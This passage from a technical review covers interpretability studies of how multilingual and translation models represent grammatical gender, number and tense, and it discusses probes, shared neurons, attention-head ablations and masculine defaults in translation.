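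Selectivity was the share of translations in which none of the probes for other grammatical categories changed its label. As in the test by You and colleagues, an intervention that does nothing would get a perfect score. The measure also doesn't cover vocabulary, so the change from "plant" to "reactor" would not have lowered the score.

Brinkmann and colleagues do not describe a control in which they raised a random feature to a similar multiple of its maximum. Such a control would be especially useful because they used one feature per category and so pushed each category in only one direction, such as from present to past. Changing the tense neuron in the 2018 translator worked in both directions, which is a stricter test.

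The gender test is also limited to sentences about people with names like Louis and Charlotte, so it covers personal gender but not the gender of words for things. Because the name indicates which pronoun to expect, a successful intervention produces a mistranslation such as "Louis accepted because she". This shows that the feature can override the evidence in the sentence. Testing sentences about an unnamed nurse or doctor, where English leaves the gender open, would show whether the feature can choose between two correct translations.

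A sparse autoencoder may not be the best tool for such changes. The group cites evidence that simpler methods can steer a model more precisely. One of these methods shifts the model's internal state by the difference between two averages, much as Antverg and Belinkov did with neurons.

### Why masculine and singular overlap

Masculine and singular share 40.6% of their features in Llama, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of different grammatical values. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many words express both at once. French *il* ("he") is masculine and singular, and changing either value changes the word.

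In German the connection is even closer, because articles and pronouns show gender only in the singular. "The" is *der*, *die* or *das* in the singular, but *die* for all genders in the plural, so any article or pronoun that is recognizably masculine is also singular. A feature that is active on *der* and *er* ("he") will therefore help both a probe for masculine and a probe for singular, even if the model represents gender and number separately elsewhere. The 40.6% may reflect the grammar of these languages as much as how Llama represents them.

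Either way, the overlap makes it harder to change number or gender alone. For example, the singular of the French sentence *Elles sont arrivées* ("They arrived", about women) is *Elle est arrivée*. If the "singular" feature also promotes *il*, the result may be *Il est arrivé* ("He arrived"), which changes the gender too. A better choice of feature could avoid this in French, but the problem can be unavoidable in German. *Sie lachen* ("they laugh") has no masculine version, so the only way to give it a masculine pronoun is to write *er lacht* ("he laughs"), which also changes the number.

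The overlap is consistent with the finding that unintended changes were rare, because the 40.6% describes whole sets of features, while the translation test used a single feature that the researchers had picked by hand. Raising several features from the "singular" set at once would carry a greater risk of changing gender too.

### Shared neurons

Earlier evidence of sharing comes from neurons, which need no autoencoder. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, compared 43 languages in multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R. A neuron here is one entry in a word's vector after the last layer. For each language and grammatical category, they looked for the 50 most informative neurons with a probe of the form

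*p*(label | *h*) = Σ*_C* *p*(label | *h*, *C*) × *p*(*C*)

where *h* is the word's vector and *C* is the subset of neurons that the probe may use. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so training samples them. The result is one probe that works with many different subsets, and the researchers can then add neurons one at a time and keep whichever helps most. They also made sure that no dictionary word appeared in both the training and the test data. A probe that had merely memorised words would therefore have failed.

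On average, two languages had about 20% of their top 50 neurons in common, or 10 neurons. Chance would produce two or three. The next table gives the share of language pairs whose overlap was significantly greater than chance:

| Category | Languages | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 37 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 28 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 26 | 8% | 23% | 12% |

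Number is shared much more widely than gender or tense. This makes sense, because "two dogs" is plural in any language that marks number, while a noun's gender can differ between languages. The sun is feminine in German (*die Sonne*) and masculine in French (*le soleil*), so a neuron that tracked noun gender in one language would often be wrong in the other.

Related languages shared more neurons, and so did languages with more training text. The large version of XLM-R had fewer significant overlaps than the base version in most grammatical categories, though number was an exception. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that a small model has to reuse neurons across languages because it lacks room for separate ones. Llama is many times larger than XLM-R and also shares across languages, which suggests that lack of room is not the whole reason, although the two studies measured different units.

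Stańczak and colleagues did not intervene on the neurons, so their result concerns where the models encode grammar, not what they use to produce it. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) does use interventions, in the same kind of analysis that Vig and colleagues applied to gender in GPT-2. It finds that models that generate text from left to right share neurons for agreement across languages.

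Models that learn dozens of languages at once make it difficult to tell how one language affects another. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* avoids this by training small models, each on English and one of 15 other languages. The overlap between neurons for English grammar depended on how similar the other language's grammar was to English, especially when the model had trained longer on the other language before the researchers added English. Ablating different parts of the models showed that attention units in the late layers, not MLP neurons, carried the other language's influence into the prediction.

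### Shared attention heads

In pythia-1b, an attention head copied the plural from the subject to the place where the model predicts the verb. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, tested whether models use the same heads for this in different languages. They studied 29 languages in models from five families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Verbs change with the subject in 24 of the languages, but not in four others, at least in the forms tested. English is in between, since "speak" changes only with "he", "she" or "it".

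The prompts were translations of "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", and the model had to supply the verb. The researchers swapped the output of one head at a time between two prompts with different pronouns. They scored each head the way Yao and colleagues measured sufficiency, dividing the shift from the swap by the shift from changing the pronoun itself. A score of 25% would mean the head moves the model a quarter of the way from *hablo* ("I speak") to *habla* ("she speaks").

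Doing this for every head gives a map of the important heads in each language. The maps of languages with changing verbs were clearly similar, even when the languages were not closely related. They were less similar to those of the four languages whose verbs do not change. For that comparison the researchers had to use a looser measure, the rise in the correct form's score, because those four languages have no second form to compare it with.

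English is the most informative case. Its map resembled those of the other languages more when one of the pronouns required "speaks" than when both took "speak". Both conditions used English, so the difference must come from whether the verb has to change. This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than a general similarity between languages, since two maps could also look alike because the same heads help with any prompt of this form.

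Gidi and colleagues also report that the important heads behave alike in different languages, with an average similarity of about 0.93, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. They described each head only by the shares of its attention that go to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to everything else. The last share averages over two thirds, so most heads will look alike. Even the average profiles of languages with and without changing verbs, which are supposed to differ, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Averages tend to resemble each other more than individual heads do, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a comparison with randomly chosen heads would show how much of the 0.93 is specific to agreement.

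The prompts resemble a grammar exercise more than ordinary text, and the researchers kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly. They also left out the MLP neurons that detect the plural and favour the verb. The same head could carry different signals in two languages. Researchers could test this directly by inserting the head's output from a Spanish sentence into a German one and checking whether the German verb changes.

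## How "she" reaches a translation, and what ablation does to it

An attention head can carry number from a pronoun to a verb within one language. A translator also has to carry gender from one language into another. In the French sentence *La rédactrice a terminé son travail*, the article and noun show that the writer is a woman, but *son* agrees with *travail* ("work") and would be the same for a man. In the English translation, "The writer has finished her work", only "her" shows the writer's gender.

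*Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation* (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) traces how gender gets from the French noun to the English pronoun. When the decoder writes the pronoun, it could get the gender by attending directly to *la rédactrice*, by using its own representation of "writer" if that already contains the gender, or by attending to *son* if the encoder has stored the gender there. These routes can all operate at once. To test them, the researchers changed a word's whole vector, not single neurons.

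### Gender in every word

The researchers put about 1,700 French occupations into this one sentence, each in a feminine and a masculine version, which gave 3,394 sentences. Their translator, a transformer with 76 million parameters, chose the right pronoun for 78.5% of the masculine sentences and 26.3% of the feminine ones. When both the article and the noun were feminine, as in *la rédactrice*, it wrote "her" in 33.3% of cases, "his" in 18.5%, and neither in 48.2%. Many of the occupations were rare words that it translated badly. The European Commission's own translation system wrote "her" in 94% of the same cases, so the task is feasible.

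The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the subject's gender from the vector of a single other word:

| French word | Accuracy after encoder layer 1 | Accuracy after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* ("has") | 80.4% | 91.0% |
| *terminé* ("finished") | 75.1% | 89.3% |
| *son* ("his" or "her") | 80.6% | 90.0% |
| *travail* ("work") | 76.4% | 86.0% |
| full stop | 59.5% | 86.4% |

The encoder lets every word draw information from every other word, and by the last layer it has copied the subject's gender even into the full stop. The decoder spreads gender in the same way. A probe could predict the subject's gender with about 90% accuracy from the decoder's vector for "the", a word whose form never changes with gender. Probes trained on random labels scored about 50%.

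A follow-up, *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows* (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), replaced the article with *chaque* ("each"), which has no gender. Accuracy in the last layer fell to about 70%. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because about a third of the sentences have a noun with the same form for both genders. When the researchers instead added an adjective that shows gender, *français* or *française*, accuracy rose to 97–100%.

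### Why changing one word does little

The decoder has to translate *son* as "his" or "her", so the vector for *son* is an obvious place to intervene. In the 2021 study, the researchers replaced this vector, after the encoder's last layer, with the one from *la pharmacienne a terminé son travail* (a female pharmacist) or *le facteur a terminé son travail* (a postman). They also tried the average over all sentences. The table shows the pronouns in the resulting translations, combining masculine and feminine subjects.

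| Vector used for *son* | "her" | "his" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.4% | 57.1% | 29.5% |
| From the pharmacist sentence | 17.3% | 56.8% | 25.9% |
| Average | 13.2% | 57.4% | 29.4% |
| From the postman sentence | 13.8% | 57.0% | 29.2% |

The feminine vector raised the share of "her" by only 3.9 points. The share of "his" hardly fell, so most of the gain came from translations that previously had neither pronoun. A probe can predict gender from *son* with 90% accuracy, but the decoder makes little use of the gender information at that word.

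Counting pronouns can miss small shifts in probability. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Biais de genre dans un système de traduction automatique neuronale*, therefore made the decoder write the correct English words up to the pronoun and then compared the probabilities of "his":

*r* = 1 − P("his" | feminine subject) / P("his" | masculine subject)

If "his" has a probability of 24% after *la rédactrice* and 60% after *le rédacteur*, *r* is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the subject's gender makes no difference, *r* is 0. The researchers tried three interventions:

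| Intervention | Median *r* before | Median *r* after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace *son* with an unknown word before the first layer | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Average the feminine and masculine vectors of *son* after the last layer | 0.558 | 0.559 |
| Average the feminine and masculine vectors of the occupation after the last layer | 0.558 | 0.549 |

The first intervention had a large effect, but it removed more than gender. Without *son*, little in the input indicates a possessive, and the researchers suspect that "the" became more likely instead. The other two interventions removed only the gender from one word's vector, and *r* barely changed.

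In 94.5% of the test sentences, the English words before the pronoun are the same for a woman and a man, so the decoder can get the gender only from the French vectors. If the researchers had averaged the vectors of all the French words at once, *r* would have been exactly 0 in those sentences. The French words must therefore carry the gender between them, and the decoder can do without the copy in *son* or the one in the noun. After an intervention on the noun, *la* still differs from *le*, and *a*, *terminé* and *son* still contain what the encoder copied into them. The researchers averaged only one word at a time. Averaging two at a time, then three, would show how many copies the decoder needs.

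The researchers averaged the noun's vectors only after the encoder had finished copying its gender. They point out that making the same change before the first layer could have stopped the gender from spreading.

### A head start for "his"

The translator also starts with a preference for "his". To measure it, the 2022 follow-up compared the translator with a language model trained only on the English half of the same data. The language model sees "The writer has finished" but no French. These are the average probabilities for occupations where both the French article and the noun show gender:

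| What the model has read | "his" | "her" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words only | 15.8% | 2.2% | 7.2 |
| English words and a masculine French subject | 58.9% | 3.7% | 15.9 |
| English words and a feminine French subject | 27.8% | 21.6% | 1.3 |

The masculine subject roughly doubles the ratio, while the feminine subject divides it by 5.6. The feminine evidence has the larger effect, but on average it does not quite cancel the masculine default. The LSTM language models discussed earlier had a similar default, which clear feminine evidence could override. The comparison here is approximate because the language model is a separate network, not the translator with its French input removed.

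Word frequency probably explains much of the head start. In the training data, *son* is translated as "his" nearly three times as often as "her". Wisniewski and colleagues argue that this also makes the link to the French subject harder to learn. A model that predicts "his" from the English words alone is usually right, so training on those examples does little to change how it processes the French. In the trained model, feminine sentences did require larger adjustments than masculine ones, especially in the encoder.

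Raising the penalty for confusing the possessive pronouns during training increased accuracy on feminine subjects by only two to three points, to about 35%. The noun's frequency made a larger difference. The translator gave "her" a higher average probability than "his" (31.5% against 23.2%) for feminine nouns common enough to be a single token, but "his" was still more probable for those split into several tokens.

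### Following "she" into Italian

In the other direction, the English pronoun provides the gender and the translated noun has to show it. Manna and colleagues studied this in large language models tuned for translation, using 1,582 pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, usually "he" or "she". One pair from this kind of test is "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". A correct Italian translation uses *la bibliotecaria* for "she" and *il bibliotecario* for "he".

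A language model processes text from left to right, so its vector for "librarian" cannot contain information about a pronoun that comes later, unlike in the French encoder, where every word could draw on every other. To choose between *la* and *il* after *L'analista ha consultato*, the model must get the gender from "she" or from a later position that has already copied it.

An attention head could copy this information from "she". Each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier positions and passes on a weighted mixture of the information there. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) measured these weights in TowerInstruct, a translation model based on Llama 2. Two heads in layer 15 gave the pronoun average weights of 0.19 and 0.16 while the model wrote the Italian for the person "she" refers to, but only 0.04 and 0.03 while it wrote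 the Italian for the other person in the sentence. In our example, these heads would attend to "she" when the model translates "librarian" but give it little weight when the model translates "analyst".

High attention to a word does not show that the model uses it. These heads already attended to "she" much more in TowerBase, an intermediate version between Llama 2 and TowerInstruct, than in Llama 2. Yet TowerBase translated both sentences of a pair correctly in only 12.3% of cases, compared with 13.1% for Llama 2. Instruction tuning then raised the figure to 36.7%.

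The later study therefore removed the heads. It covered TowerInstruct and two models based on Gemma 2, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs that it translated correctly in both versions. They ranked all heads, separately for "she" and "he", by their average attention to the pronoun while the model wrote the article and noun. Then they set the output of the top head to zero, then the top two, and so on up to the top 20. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random heads.

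The researchers measured the effect at the article, where the model selects a gender, by comparing the probabilities of the most likely feminine and masculine articles. The article and noun agreed in at least 97% of the translations, so the article's gender is a good proxy for that of the whole phrase. The researchers left German out of this test because its articles are ambiguous. For example, *der* is masculine in one grammatical case and feminine in another.

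These invented probabilities show what the results might look like for the librarian. Words other than *la* and *il*, including other articles, make up the remaining probability.

| Heads removed | "She" sentence: *la* / *il* | "He" sentence: *la* / *il* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% / 15% | 4% / 92% |
| 2 | 58% / 37% | 6% / 90% |
| 4 | 35% / 60% | 9% / 87% |

After four removals, the "she" sentence counts as a flip because *il* is now more probable than *la*. The "he" sentence does not flip.

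### How often the gender flipped

The number of removed heads in the next table differs by model because the researchers chose the point where each model's probabilities began to level off. "Feminine flips" are "she" sentences whose translations became masculine, and "masculine flips" are "he" sentences whose translations became feminine.

| Model | Target language | Pairs tested | Heads removed | Feminine flips | Masculine flips |
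|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | Italian | 358 | 4 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| TowerInstruct | French | 398 | 5 | 79.1% | 4.3% |
| TowerInstruct | Spanish | 336 | 6 | 74.7% | 6.2% |
| GemmaX2 | Italian | 403 | 12 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| GemmaX2 | French | 603 | 17 | 51.9% | 8.1% |
| GemmaX2 | Spanish | 521 | 17 | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| TowerPlus | Italian | 673 | 7 | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| TowerPlus | French | 765 | 16 | 27.8% | 1.4% |
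| TowerPlus | Spanish | 656 | 15 | 19.2% | 0.6% |

In Italian, removing four of TowerInstruct's 1,024 attention heads turned 266 of 358 feminine cases masculine, but only 34 masculine cases feminine. Removing up to 20 random heads left the probabilities largely unchanged, so the effect depends on which heads are removed. As with Llama's gender neurons, random removal is a weak control. Removing heads that attend strongly to another word, such as "librarian", would be a stricter test.

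The models also differed in how the damage built up as more heads were removed. In TowerInstruct, the masculine article became more likely than the feminine one after four to six removals. In GemmaX2, the probability of the feminine article dropped with the first removal, then dropped further at the seventh in Italian and French and at the twelfth in Spanish. In TowerPlus, it declined gradually.

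With GemmaX2 in Italian, 31.3% of feminine cases flipped when the job was stereotypically female, and 69.8% when it was stereotypically male. Without the evidence from "she", the model seems to rely on the gender it associates with the job. TowerPlus showed almost no difference, with 28.8% and 26.1%.

### Evidence against a default

Manna and colleagues interpret these heads as a correction mechanism rather than a switch with one setting for each gender. In their view, the model produces a masculine form by default, and the heads supply the evidence it needs to produce a feminine one.

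The researchers measured the default by changing the pronoun to "they" and counting how often the translated noun was masculine, when they could detect its gender. The table compares this rate with the share of pairs that each model translated correctly in both versions. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 are the models before translation tuning.

| Model | Italian: both correct | Italian: masculine with "they" | Spanish: both correct | Spanish: masculine with "they" |
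|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9% | 85.8% | 16.4% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 76.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 10.2% | 85.7% | 20.4% | 87.4% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 78.1% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 89.1% | 87.0% | 92.8% |

TowerPlus uses the pronoun best and also has the strongest masculine default. A model can therefore learn to use "she" without writing fewer masculine forms when the pronoun is missing. This is consistent with masculine forms being a default that evidence such as "she" can override.

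The flip rates support a one-sided mechanism less strongly than they seem to. Suppose the model favours *il* by 2 points on a logarithmic scale by default, "he" adds 4 points for *il*, and "she" adds 4 points for *la*. The intact model then favours *il* by 6 after "he" and *la* by 2 after "she". If an ablation removes the pronoun's contribution, the model favours *il* by 2 in both sentences. The ablation therefore flips only the feminine cases, even though the heads carried equally strong evidence for both genders.

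The probabilities help to distinguish the two possibilities. In this example, the chance of *il* over *la* in the "he" sentence would fall from 99.8% to 88%, but in the experiment, masculine probabilities barely changed. This suggests that these heads contribute less after "he". Comparing log probabilities would be a better test, because a probability close to 100% can hide a large change in the underlying scores.

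The sentences with "they" offer another rough check. If removing the heads made TowerInstruct behave as if it had not read the pronoun, its flip rates should resemble its defaults:

| Language | "They" gives masculine | "She" flips to masculine | "They" gives feminine | "He" flips to feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 76.3% | 74.3% | 23.7% | 9.5% |
| French | 73.3% | 79.1% | 26.7% | 4.3% |
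| Spanish | 77.7% | 74.7% | 22.3% | 6.2% |

The flip rates for "she" are in line with the default. For "he", they are well below it, so the model may still be getting masculine evidence from somewhere else. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the defaults come from the full test set and the flip rates come from the minority of pairs that TowerInstruct translated correctly.

*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study of three older translation systems, and its results are consistent with a separate masculine route. In two of the systems, attention to feminine pronouns was concentrated in a few heads, while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more spread out. All three systems translated the librarian pair correctly, but none produced *la meccanica* for a female mechanic.

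The heads account for much less in TowerPlus. In Italian, the model defaults to the masculine 89.1% of the time, yet ablating the seven heads flipped only 27.2% of its feminine cases to masculine. The pronoun must still influence the article without those heads, much as gender still reached "her" after Wisniewski's group had neutralised a French word.

### What the ablation could have missed

One possible explanation is that ranking heads by their attention to "she" misses indirect routes. A head might copy the gender from "she" to "knows" or "books" while the model is reading the English sentence. When the model writes the article, a second head could get the gender from that word without attending to "she". This second head would get a low rank, however important it was. Backup heads might also compensate for the ablated ones.

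The choice of sentences also limits the comparison between models. The researchers had to start from correct translations, since a model that already writes *il* for a female librarian has no feminine form for ablation to remove. The Italian results therefore cover 23% of the pairs for TowerInstruct and 43% for TowerPlus, and they do not explain why the models fail on the rest. The heads might not detect the pronoun, or they might detect it but have too little influence to override the default.

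The researchers also zeroed the heads' outputs but never swapped them between the two sentences of a pair. As with the plural detectors in pythia-1b, zeroing could have a one-sided effect because the outputs are already close to zero after "he".

Replacing the heads' outputs in the "he" sentence with those from the "she" sentence would test whether the heads can produce *la bibliotecaria* as well as preserve it. The reverse exchange would show whether the outputs from the "he" sentence favour the masculine more than setting the outputs to zero does. *Translation Heads* (2026) applies this kind of exchange to attention heads in translation, giving the model the same partial translation in both runs so that its predictions for the next word can be compared.

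*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) found the same asymmetry in speech translation by altering the input rather than ablating heads. It examined sentences in which English speakers describe themselves, such as "I was curious". French and Italian require a gendered adjective here, and a system may infer the gender from the speaker's voice. The researchers identified the parts of the audio that most affected the choice of gender and hid them step by step.

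In an English-to-French system, hiding the most relevant 5% turned over 70% of the feminine forms masculine. The share of masculine forms that turned feminine levelled off at about 30%. Both figures count only translations that still contained one of the two forms. Conti and colleagues conjecture that a masculine default explains the difference. In Conformer systems, which have a different architecture, the two rates were closer together.
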